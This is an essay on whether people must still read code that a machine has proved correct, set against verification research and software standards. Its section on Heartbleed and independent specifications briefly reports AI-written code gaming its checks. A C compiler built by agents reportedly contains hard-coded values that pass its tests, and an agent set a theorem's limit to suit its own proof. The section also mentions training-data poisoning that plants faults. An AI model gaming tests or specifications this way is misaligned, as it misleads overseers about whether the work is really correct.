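# Whether a Human Must Still Read Code That a Machine Has Proved Correct

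## What code review and a machine-checked proof each establish

Code review and formal verification are two ways of deciding whether a program is fit to run. In code review, a person other than the author reads a change before anyone accepts or runs it. In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification of what the program must do, then proves mathematically that the program meets it. A proof is machine-checked if a computer has checked every step. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, remarks that programmers treated such proofs as an afterthought for half a century and have only recently taken an interest.

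For most of that time, hardly anyone had to choose between the two, because hardly any software came with a proof. More software now does, so whether a person must still read code that a machine has proved correct has become a practical question. The answer depends on what a reviewer's approval and a successful machine check each establish.

### What a reviewer's approval means

Google has published a detailed account of its code reviews, which it considers more thorough than those of most companies. An engineer uploads a change with a description, and a review tool shows the difference between the old code and the new. Reviewers comment and the engineer revises, and they may repeat this several times. A satisfied reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", and without that mark the engineer cannot add it to the shared code. The mark means that the code does what its author claims and that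 another engineer can understand it. Google also wants approval from an owner of that part of the codebase, who judges whether the change belongs there, and from someone qualified in the programming language, who judges whether it follows good practice. One person often gives all three approvals.

Catching bugs is not the main benefit Google sees in this. It attaches more weight to comprehension, on the grounds that people will read a piece of code many more times than anyone writes it. Google's guide for reviewers accordingly asks them to look at every line they have been assigned and to be sure they understand what all of it does. They may skim data files and generated code. (The guide contrasts generated code with code a human wrote, and a function from a language model fits neither label well.)

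An approval is the judgement of a particular person who read the change, understood it and found nothing seriously wrong. Reviewers can follow only a few cases in their heads, so their approval doesn't cover every possible input. But they can object to anything, including a missing permission check that nobody thought to write down or a correct function that nobody needs. A proof covers every input the specification allows, but it establishes only the properties someone wrote down.

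### From program to verdict

Proof starts from a program and its specification. The specification is often a contract made up of a precondition, which must hold when a function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. Loops also need an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a tool then translates the annotated program into proof obligations, the logical claims that must all hold for the program to count as verified.

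When a line of code reads element *i* of an array with *n* elements, one obligation is to prove that 0 ≤ *i* < *n* whenever the program reaches that line, whatever the inputs. If the line is inside a loop, another is to prove that each pass through the loop leaves the invariant true. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software, nearly all of it written and proved by AI agents, in which about 77,700 lines of code produced 49,280 obligations.

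For code to be proved correct, a proof checker, the program that accepts or rejects proofs, has to accept a proof of every obligation. An open obligation doesn't necessarily mean the code is wrong. Philipp's agents sorted their open obligations into real bugs, missing contracts, weak invariants, missing statements of what a piece of code leaves unchanged, and limits of the prover. Once the checker has accepted a proof of every obligation, the program is known to meet its specification for every input the specification allows.

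Some tools, including Dafny, SPARK (a subset of the Ada language) and Verus (for Rust), search for proofs automatically. The programmer writes contracts next to the code, and a solver such as Z3 looks for the proofs. If it fails, the programmer adds a hint, such as a stronger invariant, and tries again.

Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are proof assistants. A person or an AI agent writes the proof as a series of commands, called tactics in Rocq, each of which replaces the current goal with others until none remain. The kernel, a small trusted core of the checker, then checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how clumsy or unreliable its author was.

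Leonardo de Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a kernel of a few thousand lines is small enough for people to audit completely, while push-button solvers return only a pass or fail, which gives an AI nothing to work from. He created Lean, so he has a stake in the matter, and Philipp had a better experience with SPARK. Failed obligations came with a precise error message and often a counterexample, which the agents used to repair their code. The solvers got stuck on two obligations, and the agents finished those in Isabelle.

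### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that no element of the output may be greater than the one after it. Here is a program that meets the specification.

```
def sort(xs):
    return []
```

Suppose a sorting function returns an empty list for every input, and the claim to be proved is that no neighbouring elements in its output are out of order. An empty list has no neighbouring elements, so the claim is true and a checker is right to accept it. Anyone who glanced at the code would see that it is useless for sorting.

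A second requirement is that every value *v* must occur as many times in the output as in the input. If the input is [3], the value 3 occurs once there but not at all in the program's output, so the new obligation is false and the program fails. If the requirement were only that the same values appear, a program could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and still pass. Requiring only an output of the same length would be worse, because a program could pass by returning all zeros.

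The example separates three questions that the phrase "proved correct" tends to run together.

A machine-checked proof establishes that the code meets the specification. The program above met it at first and later did not, although the code had not changed.

*Is the specification what we wanted?* A faithful specification requires all the behaviour its users intended and nothing contrary to it. The checker cannot test for this because it has no access to anyone's intentions. Even the repaired sorting specification doesn't determine which of two Smiths comes first when customer records are sorted by surname, which may matter to users. It also sets no limit on running time, so a program that took a week to sort a thousand names would satisfy it.

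Real specifications have gaps of this kind too. De Moura's essay includes a theorem that an AI agent proved about its own Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. It guarantees that if you compress any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, at any compression level, and then decompress it, you get the original back. That is useful, but two functions that each copied their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem while compressing nothing. The reason to think the agent's version does compress data is that it also passed zlib's existing tests.

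In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report the first machine-checked proof of correctness for a complete general-purpose operating-system kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system. They concede that a program proved against a specification inherits the specification's bugs, but reply that their specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it more easily. This is a good reply, provided that someone does examine the specification for bugs.

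*Is the proved code what runs?* A proof of the sorting function is usually about its source text. A compiler then translates that text, a processor executes the result, and the function may call library code that nobody has proved. These are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold in practice but that the proof does not establish. The verification boundary separates code covered by a proof from code that is relied on without one. It can run through a single product. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the original proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and left out the 1,200 lines that start the machine up.

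With extra work, a team can reduce how much it must trust without proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves its theorem about the compiled bytes of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It still depends on the Rocq checker and the paper's model of the hardware.

### Correct, or merely free of crashes

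The empty-list program also shows why it matters which property a proof establishes. The program never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses uninitialized memory. A SPARK proof that a program does none of these things establishes the absence of run-time errors. This is useful because such errors can crash a program or open it to attack, but a program without them can still compute the wrong result. Functional correctness is the stronger property that the program computes what its specification requires.

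People call code "verified" whether the proof establishes functional correctness or only the absence of run-time errors. In Philipp's collection, the agents proved functional correctness for the hash functions, the AES cipher and the key-exchange function X25519, whose mathematics is simple enough to model. For every protocol stack and every post-quantum scheme (cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers), they proved only the absence of run-time errors.

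The difference showed up in the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving session keys. The checker accepted every proof obligation because none of them concerned the order of those fields. The initial handshake with another SSH program appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet was wrong. A buyer told that an SSH component is "formally verified" should first ask which property the vendor proved.

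### Why the question has become pressing

The question used to have little practical importance because proofs took so much work. Klein and colleagues put the seL4 proof at about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, with 9 spent on tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. (Trustworthy Systems also gives a figure of about 25, which includes design, documentation and coding.) The proof was 200,000 lines long, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of code took half a person-day and 23 lines of proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to this effort than to any limit of the theory.

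AI has greatly reduced the work of producing a proof. With AI agents helping to write the proofs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days to go from an idea to a finished theorem about xv6, an operating system of 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The two researchers laid out the plan and wrote prompts that came to about three times the length of their paper. The comparison with seL4 is loose. The seL4 proof shows that every call to the kernel finishes, whereas the xv6 theorem limits what the system may output without guaranteeing that it ever outputs anything. But xv6 runs on several processor cores at once, a difficulty the seL4 team put off. The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich see no need to inspect it because Rocq has checked it.

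Other measurements support this, but they vary widely. Philipp estimates that supervising agents costs 20 to 40 times less than verifying by hand, but offers this only as an illustration, based on one comparison between six hours of supervision and six weeks of a junior developer's work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6% on proofs from seL4, and says the system cut experts' proof-writing effort by an average of 71.1%. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a benchmark of 849 tasks from verified Rust projects on which the best agent solves over 80%. Tu and colleagues' agent proved only 30.9% of the lemmas they extracted from test programs. A program remains unverified if even one obligation is open, so an 80% success rate still leaves someone with work to do, though far less than in 2009.

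Meanwhile, there is much more code to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the figure counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude, so it measures volume, not importance. An AI laboratory is also an extreme case. Fortune (2026) gives about 30% for Microsoft in April 2025 and, citing a study in *Science*, about 29% for Python functions by American programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Those figures are older and may well have risen.

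Code review depends on the ratio of code to readers. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It now has Claude examine each proposed change before it is merged. That may be useful, but this report defines code review as reading by a person, so Claude's examination does not count.

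### The decision

Someone who receives a program together with a machine-checked proof can do one of three things before running it.

When a program has a proof, reviewers can read all of the code, as they would without one. They can read only certain parts, such as the code outside the verification boundary or the routines where a mistake could kill someone, but then they have to say which parts. Or they can read none of it, which Kleppmann expects to become normal. He compares this to how programmers ignore the machine code a compiler produces, though he would still want expertise and careful thought to go into the specification.

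Whether a human must read proved code can vary within a system. The engineers responsible for an infusion pump might read every line of the routine that sets the dose, even if it has been proved correct, but skip the proved code that sorts the event log.

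## The arguments for and against running proved code unread

The arguments for running proved code unread are recent and come mostly from people who build proof tools or hope that more programmers will use them. The best-known arguments against it were published between 1979 and 1988, when hardly anyone had a proved program to run, and some are more convincing today than others.

### The comparison with compilers

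Kleppmann argues that reviewers can stop reading code that has been proved correct. He reasons that a proof covers every input, including odd cases that nobody would think to test, and that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. If both premises hold, a reviewer would be looking for violations of the specification that can't exist. He says he would much prefer AI-written code with a proof to handcrafted code.

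A proof rules out only faults that violate the specification. Kleppmann concedes that the difficulty moves to writing the specification, and suggests that AI agents could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. He says subtleties might get lost, but he considers the risk manageable. Congdon, a programmer who shares most of Kleppmann's hopes, is less sure. He points out that people can't usefully review a specification written by an AI unless they know the proof system well enough to find the holes, and few people do. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs of this kind. Reading a specification takes less skill, so more people must be able to do it, but far fewer than can read Python.

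Programmers have good reasons for not reading the machine code that a compiler produces, but not all of those reasons apply to proved code. A compiler may have millions of users, so a fault in it tends to show up in somebody's program, and the repair then reaches everyone. A proved program may have a single owner and a specification that nobody else uses. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis drew a similar contrast in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) between algorithms, whose specifications suit anyone and stay the same for decades, and real systems, whose specifications are specific to one customer and change daily or even hourly. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French National Railroad, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

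A programmer who skips the machine code can also still read the source code, which gives a full account of what the program will compute because the compiler translates all of it. With a proved program, the specification takes the place of the source, and it is often partial. The zlib theorem would hold for functions that compress nothing, and the specification of the SSH component left open the order of two fields, although only one order was correct. Programmers would soon start reading machine code if a compiler preserved only part of what they wrote and filled in the rest arbitrarily.

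The comparison between proved code and machine code works best when the specification is itself a program. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura suggests that a user and an AI write a slow program that is obviously correct, after which the AI writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent. A person can read the slow program as source code, and has about as much reason to read the fast one as to read machine code. But two programs can return the same outputs while one of them leaks a secret key through the time it takes to run. De Moura uses such a leak as an example of a fault that testers and reviewers would miss. A proof that the outputs are equivalent would not rule it out either, so a separate proof about timing would be needed.

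### Heartbleed and the independent standard

De Moura argues that software needs proofs because code review and testing won't keep up with AI-written code. Both missed Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library, for two years. AI now produces code much faster than people do, and people stop reading its output carefully when they find it good enough most of the time.

This is a good argument for adding proofs but a weaker one for dropping review. Reviewers missed Heartbleed in code that had no proof, which doesn't show what they would find in code that has one. A proof also rules out only the kinds of bugs it covers. Heartbleed let attackers read past the end of a block of memory, so a proof that the code had no run-time errors would have ruled it out, but the same proof would not have caught a missing permission check.

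De Moura also argues that a specification defines "correct" independently of the AI that wrote the code, and that the AI can't game it because a proof covers all inputs. An adversary who had poisoned an AI's training data could plant faults too subtle for reviewers to notice, and could study the test suite to make sure the faults got past it. Even without an adversary, code can be written to fit the tests. According to de Moura, a C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents contains hard-coded values that satisfy its tests.

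The empty-list sorting function shows that an author can game a weak specification. De Millo and colleagues insisted that a proof that a program agrees with its specification has value only if people derive the two independently. That independence is easy to lose in practice, because when a program fails, its developers change either the program or the specification with the other in mind.

De Moura's zlib example shows this on a small scale. The AI agent chose the theorem's limit on data size because that limit was enough to complete the proof. The agent therefore set part of the standard that its own code had to meet. Most users will never notice the limit, but nobody asked for it, and a successful check does not show that nobody did.

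### Code that arrives with its own proof

The idea of running code unread because a machine has checked it dates back to at least 1996. Proof-carrying code was proposed that year as a way for an operating system to safely run code from a supplier it had no reason to trust.

1. The host publishes a safety policy, which sets out what the code may assume when it starts and the rules for proving that it is safe. The policy might specify which parts of memory the code can read and write.
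2. The supplier writes the program in machine code, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the code and the proof together in one file.
3. The host works out, from the code it has received, what the proof has to establish, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the check succeeds, the host runs the code without adding any safety checks while it runs.

Nobody at the host reads the code or needs to know who sent it. If someone tampers with the file on the way, the check will usually fail. Any altered code that passes still obeys the policy, so it is safe to run.

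The inventors tried this on packet filters, small programs that pick out particular network messages. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly language and generated all the proofs automatically. The host took 1 to 3 milliseconds to load each filter and check its proof, which it had to do only once. After that, the filters ran inside the kernel faster than any other safe filters that the inventors knew of.

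This arrangement is reasonable because the host needs only protection from damage. One policy can cover every filter from every supplier, so one careful reading of the policy is enough for all of them. In this respect the arrangement is closer to the compiler case than most proved programs are. A filter that picked out all the wrong messages would also pass without endangering the host, but anyone who wanted the right messages would need a different proof, some tests or a look at the code.

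Linux already accepts programs on a similar basis. Its eBPF mechanism lets people load small programs into the running kernel, and no person has to read them first. A verifier analyzes each program itself, without a proof from the supplier, and rejects any that it can't show to be safe. Safe roughly means that the program will finish and will touch only the memory it is allowed to. The verifier has had bugs, however, and some let through programs that could corrupt kernel memory.

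### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues thought formal verification was bound to fail, and argued from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate it in their own terms and use it in their own work. Errors come to light in the process, sometimes slowly. One published proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs can't go through this process, because they are so long and dull that nobody will ever read them, and that they therefore can't give anyone more confidence in a program.

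The paper correctly predicted that people would not read these proofs. Even the people who produced the xv6 proof see no need to read it. But the paper's conclusion doesn't follow, because a proof checker's kernel, which checks every step, can catch invalid steps more reliably than referees can. The paper also predicted that no verifier would ever return "VERIFIED" for a large real-life program. Thirty years later, the seL4 team had a machine-checked proof of an operating-system kernel.

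Critics have objected to the paper since it was published. *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, credits it with some excellent observations but says it argues against a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held. Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when an editor chose the paper for a collection of classics, a colleague accused it of "polemical overreach".

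Other parts of the argument have lasted better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to translate one into the other informally, and no proof can cover that step. If nobody reads the code, that step happens when someone writes the specification. Even if the proof is sound, people then need to read the specification, argue about it and use it, as mathematicians do with a theorem. This is feasible for seL4, whose specification is shorter and simpler than its code.

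The paper also warned of a "Titanic effect". As designers become convinced that a system can't fail, they remove its redundancy, and when it does fail, it fails badly. The example was Euclid, a programming language for verified programs. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they didn't expect verified programs to have any. Engineers who stop reviewing code because it has a proof also remove a redundancy, so they have more reason to keep the others, such as a mechanical limit on how fast an infusion pump can deliver a drug.

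### The machine and the moon

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification is impossible in principle. As Barwise explains the argument in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, verification is meant to guarantee how a program will perform. Mathematical proof can give certainty about abstract things such as algorithms, but a running program is part of a physical machine, and people can know what a physical machine will do only from experience, which never gives certainty. So no proof can guarantee a program's performance.

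Barwise agreed that a machine is not the same thing as a mathematical model of it, but he didn't think this made verification impossible. Engineers and physicists always prove theorems about models, and they trust the results when they have good evidence that the model fits. He thought that the models of computers were better than most. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is always true, a one-step proof shows that any program satisfies it. The same example shows how little "verified" can mean, since such a proof applies equally to every program.

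Fetzer's objection isn't a reason to read proved code, because reading can't show how the physical machine will behave either. A reviewer can't tell from source code whether a chip will overheat. Testing on the real machine can reveal that, and people still test seL4. According to Paulson, they test how fast the proved code runs, whether its interface is what was intended, and the parts that the proof assumes are correct. Better proofs can narrow the gap between model and machine but can't close it. The xv6 proof, for example, narrows it by starting from the compiled bytes.

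*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) raises a related objection that is harder to answer. It finds no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have prevented an American early-warning system's false alarm on 5 October 1960. That day, a station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States after picking up radar signals reflected from the rising moon.

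Smith argues that people write both a program and its specification in terms of a model, which includes some features of the world, such as missiles and radar signals, and leaves out the rest. A proof establishes that the program and the specification agree, and Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". No proof of the program shows that the model fits the world, so a program proved correct may still not do what its programmers intended.

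In *Automation and Validation*, Cook describes looking into collision-avoidance software while working for Amazon's drone programme. He found that the guarantees for formally verified software covered only unrealistic conditions, such as two objects flying at precisely the same altitude and constant velocity. He remarks that nobody would need collision-avoidance software if everything flew like that.

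A better proof about the same model wouldn't help with any of this. A person might notice what the model leaves out, but reading the code is a poor way to find it, because code written without considering the moon is unlikely to remind a reader of it. In 1960 the people assessing the threat relied on knowing that international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. So Smith's objection is a reason to have someone who knows radar, or pharmacology, examine the assumptions behind the specification, and to give people time to overrule the system.

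How much weight this argument deserves depends on the program. Smith thought that models work best where the relevant things are regular and clearly defined, as in a warehouse inventory. A hash function hardly depends on the outside world, but a program that doses drugs depends on how fast patients absorb them. Smith notes that its designers might model absorption using body weight, surface area or some more complex function of weight, age and sex. A team could prove the program correct for any of these models, including one that was wrong for children.

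Proposals for provably safe AI would similarly let people leave the system itself unread, but they would have to understand its specification. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested in 2023 that people could rely on an AI system they don't understand if it came with a proof that it met their requirements and they could trust the proof checker. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that such a guarantee should also rest on an explicit model of the world, which people would have to understand too but could at least examine for omissions. Andrew Dickson objected the same year that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail to get strong guarantees about the threats that matter most.

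### Changing a program that nobody understands

Most programs change after they go into use. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of how the program handles some part of the world, which he called a theory. People who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to fit in a change. He thought the code and its documentation, including any specification, can't convey all of this. If he is right, nobody can change a program well without understanding it, even if it has been proved correct.

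His main evidence came from a compiler that a second group of programmers wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, full documentation and advice from the first group. In several major cases they still proposed patches that ignored what the compiler could already do and would have ruined its simple design. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives that fitted the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the new programmers' additions had made it useless.

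Naur considered a program dead once the team that held its theory broke up, even if it kept running and producing useful results. By that standard, a program that an AI wrote and proved correct, and that no person ever understood, was never alive. It may still run perfectly well, but problems arise when someone wants to change it.

Kleppmann's comparison suggests a way round this. Programmers change the source and recompile it instead of patching the machine code. In the same way, a team could change the specification and have an AI agent write and prove a new program. This works if the specification includes everything users depend on. Otherwise, the new program may differ from the old one in anything the specification leaves open, such as the order of customers who share a surname.

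Naur wrote that programmers can usually get the behaviour they want in many ways, some of which fit the design while others are just patches. A proof checker would accept all of them because they are all correct, so a stronger proof wouldn't resolve his objection.

But his evidence gives code review only limited support. The second group had all of the code and still didn't understand the design, so a reviewer who spends an hour on a change is unlikely to form a theory of the program. Naur also describes an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, and they easily solved problems that other groups with full documentation could not. A team that has to repair a program quickly when it fails needs people who know it that well. If the team can take the program out of service and regenerate it, it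 can put off reading the code until it has a reason to.

### Someone has to answer for it

If a program injures somebody, a person should be able to answer for the decision to run it. One argument holds that someone must therefore have read the code, because people can't answer for what they don't understand. Smith makes a similar point when he observes that correctness and responsibility don't coincide. A court-martial can convict soldiers who murder women and children even if they were following strict orders, because we expect people to use their judgement when their instructions are wrong or incomplete. People still have that responsibility when they run a proved program, however good the proof is.

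The argument is weak where it infers that an engineer who must understand the code must also read it. An engineer who approves an infusion pump is responsible for its processor without having read the processor's design. The engineer has to defend the decision to rely on it. With proved code, that means being able to explain what the theorem guarantees, what it assumes and why that was enough for a device that gives people drugs.

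Suppose the theorem guarantees that the pump's software never commands a rate above the prescribed one. An engineer asked about an overdose can then give a better answer than a reviewer who read the code and thought it looked right. But if a patient was harmed because the pump stopped without sounding an alarm, and the theorem doesn't cover alarms, the proof is no defence. The engineer needs to be able to show that someone read or tested the alarm code.

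Someone also has to take responsibility for the specification. De Moura notes that a specification for a medical device or a voting system involves values as well as logic, and asks who decides what "correct" means. Publishing the specification lets other people see the choices in it and object to them, though it doesn't settle that question.

Manufacturers may also come to have a responsibility to prove their code correct. In *When Formal Systems Kill*, Abramson and Pike (2011) called on computer ethicists to consider when to apply formal methods. When a proof took 20 person-years, few people would have blamed a manufacturer for doing without one. As proofs take less work, a manufacturer may have to explain why it proved nothing about its dosing code, even if its engineers read every line.

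## Finding out whether a rule already requires a human reader

If a law, contract or certification standard already determines whether a human must read the code, nobody needs to weigh these arguments. An engineer who hopes to run proved code unread should first find out which rules apply to the product.

Most software standards have no legal force of their own. They bind a manufacturer because a regulator accepts them as evidence, a customer writes them into a contract, or a project makes them a condition of taking part. The document that makes a standard binding often names an edition, and the clauses can differ between editions. A payment contract may still refer to version 4.0 of the card industry's security standard, although that version was retired on 31 December 2024, according to SecurityMetrics' *Updates to PCI DSS v4.0.1*. That mismatch does little harm because 4.0.1 neither added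 nor removed requirements, but other mismatches might do more.

For each rule, the engineer needs to know whether a person must read the code, whether a proof can replace reading or testing, whether the reader must be someone other than the author, and whether it matters that an AI wrote the code. The answers often depend on how the rule defines "review", "analysis" or "independence", so a summary of the rule is not enough.

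### The rules side by side

Aircraft manufacturers follow DO-178C, and RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, adapts it for teams that use proofs. European railway suppliers use EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as the shut-off system in a chemical plant. IEC 62304 covers medical software, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has guidance, *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002).

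Other rules concern security. Licensed laboratories evaluate products under the Common Criteria, which has seven assurance levels, the highest being EAL7. Businesses that handle card payments must meet the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general framework for secure development, SP 800-218. The EU has the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, and the AI Act, whose Article 14 deals with human oversight.

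Two open-source projects, the Linux kernel and LLVM (a collection of software for building compilers), have rules specifically for AI-written code. The kernel's rules are in *AI Coding Assistants*, and LLVM's are in its AI tool policy.

| Rule and clause | Must a person read the code? | Can a proof replace reading or testing? | Must the reader be independent? | Does AI authorship matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
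| DO-178C, 6.3.4, with DO-333, FM.6.3 and FM.6.7 | No: review or analysis | Yes, but some tests on the real computer remain | For some checks, at the two highest levels | No rule on it |
| EN 50716, 7.5 and Annex A | Someone must verify the source, but not necessarily by reading all of it | It can replace some checks | Yes, at the higher safety levels | No rule on it |
| IEC 61508-3 (2010), 7.4.6.2 and 7.9.2.12 | Every module needs a review | No exemption from review | Not for the review; yes for the safety assessment | Code from an automatic tool must also meet 7.4.4 |
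| IEC 62304, 5.5.2 to 5.5.5 | No | Yes, if the manufacturer's methods and criteria allow it | No | No rule on it |
| FDA guidance (2002), 4.9 and 5.2.4 | Recommended, not binding | No stated exemption | Recommended | No rule on it |
| Common Criteria EAL7, ADV_IMP.2 and AVA_VAN.5 | Evaluators must work from the code | No: proofs about the design come on top | Yes, a licensed laboratory | No rule on it |
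| PCI DSS 4.0.1, 6.2.3 and 6.2.3.1 | No: manual or automated review | Possibly, as part of an automated review | Only if the review is manual | No separate rule |
| NIST SP 800-218, PW.7.1 | No: review, analysis or both | Yes, as a form of analysis | No | No rule on it |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I, Part II(3) | No | No rule on it | No | No rule on it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No rule on it | No | No: it covers AI systems in use |
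| Linux kernel, AI guidance | Yes | No exemption | The submitter reads first | Yes |
| LLVM, AI tool policy | Yes | No exemption | The contributor reads first | Yes |

### When a tool can do the review

Requirement 6.2.3 of PCI DSS requires code review but does not require a person to do it. It covers software that a business develops, or has someone develop, for its own use. Before release, the code must be reviewed to find existing and emerging vulnerabilities and to ensure that the developers followed secure coding guidelines. A note to the requirement allows manual review, automated review or a combination of the two. A manager who misses the note could easily assume that a person has to read the code.

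The conditions about people are in 6.2.3.1 and apply only to manual reviews. The reader must be someone other than the author and must know about review techniques and secure coding. Management must then review and approve the change. "Management" can be anyone formally accountable for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

A business that has people read its code must meet more conditions than one that only runs a scanner. The second business still can't release code just because it passes the scan. The change control rules require an authorized person to approve each change, though that person doesn't have to read the code.

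A proof checker is automated, but it's less clear that a proof counts as a review under 6.2.3. The standard's guidance suggests checking for undocumented features and checking that sensitive data doesn't end up in logs. A theorem that a function computes the right result might not rule out that it also writes a card number to a log. A business relying on a proof would probably have to scan for whatever the theorem left out and then convince its assessor.

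PCI DSS also lets a business meet a requirement's objective in its own way. For 6.2.3, the objective is that nobody can exploit the software through coding vulnerabilities. A SPARK proof that the code has no run-time errors would support only part of that much broader claim.

In NIST SP 800-218, code review means that a person looks directly at the code, and code analysis means that tools check it for problems, with or without a person's help. An automated scan therefore counts as code review under PCI DSS but not under SP 800-218. Practice PW.7.1 lets each organization decide whether to use review, analysis or both. A company whose own policy promises "code review in accordance with SP 800-218" has already chosen review, so its engineers would have to change the policy before they could stop reading the code.

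### Where proved code still needs a review

IEC 61508 leaves less room for proof to replace human review. Clause 7.4.6.2 requires a review of every module of code. Clause 7.9.2.12 requires teams to verify the source by static methods, which examine a program without running it and include both inspection and proof. The standard recommends formal proof at its middle safety levels and highly recommends it at the top one, but it never exempts a proved module from review.

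A team could argue that checking a proof is a way of reviewing a module. The standard also requires an independent safety assessment, so the team should get the assessor's written agreement before it stops reading the code. It would be expensive to learn after the plant was built that the assessor had expected signed review records.

If an automatic tool produced the code, clause 7.4.4 adds requirements for the tool. A tool whose output ends up in the running program needs a specification or manual that defines its behaviour, along with evidence that it behaves that way. This suits a compiler. A language model has no comparable specification, and it may produce different code when given the same prompt twice. It would be hard to qualify one under this clause, so the safer course is to treat its output like the work of a fallible programmer and review it. (The standard does mention artificial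 intelligence in a table of design techniques, where it advises against AI-based fault correction at all but the lowest safety level. That refers to AI that corrects faults in a running system, not to AI that writes code.)

The Common Criteria go further at EAL7, where the developer must supply proofs and the evaluators still get the code. The developer must formally describe the security policy, the product's functions and its high-level design, and prove that these descriptions correspond. The proofs need not extend to the code, so ADV_IMP.2 requires the developer to hand over the code for all the security functions and map it to the design. Under AVA_VAN.5, the evaluators use that code when they search for vulnerabilities.

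A supplier with a proof of the code itself, like the one for seL4, would therefore exceed EAL7's proof requirements but would still have to go through the evaluation. This makes sense for a security product, because the laboratory works for people who have to trust the supplier, and the supplier may have chosen which theorem to prove.

### What the medical rules leave to the manufacturer

IEC 62304 divides medical software into three classes according to the harm it could do. Software that controls an infusion pump would normally belong to Class C, because a fault could kill a patient. Even for Class C, the standard doesn't require anyone to read the code. The manufacturer must choose methods for verifying each software unit, set criteria for accepting it, carry out the verification and record the results.

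For Class C, clause 5.5.4 adds a list of matters that the criteria must cover where relevant, including the order of events, the flow of data and control, fault handling, the initialization of variables, memory management and boundary conditions. A manufacturer can go through the list and note what its proof covers. A proof of the absence of run-time errors would rule out uninitialized variables and reads outside an array, but it wouldn't show that the pump stops the motor before it sounds an alarm, or that it responds properly to a blocked tube. The manufacturer needs a stronger theorem, a test or a reader to check those behaviors.

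The FDA's guidance is more favourable to reading code. Section 5.2.4 recommends evaluating source code against the firm's coding guidelines and lists inspections and walkthroughs as common methods. Section 4.9 adds that independent evaluation is better than self-validation, especially when the risk is high, and suggests that firms unable to hire outsiders could use employees who didn't work on the design. None of this is binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach. But a manufacturer that skipped both reading and independent evaluation for a pump's dosing code should be ready to explain why its proof was a better safeguard and who checked the specification.

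### Aircraft: replacing a review with a proof

DO-178C is a set of objectives whose number and strictness depend on how much harm a failure could do. Level A covers software whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Under Section 6.3.4, source code must comply with the low-level requirements (those detailed enough to program from directly), match the software architecture, follow the coding standards and be traceable to the requirements. It must also be accurate and consistent, which includes its memory use and worst-case running time. Code that returns correct results can therefore still fail if it runs too slowly.

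A team can meet these objectives by review or by analysis. According to the standard, as quoted by AdaCore, reviews give a qualitative assessment of correctness, while analyses give repeatable evidence of it. AdaCore suggests that a team could reduce its reviewing by using formal analysis under DO-333, either alongside reviews or in their place. AdaCore sells proof tools for SPARK, so it has a reason to read the standard that way, but DO-333 does provide for formal analysis of source code.

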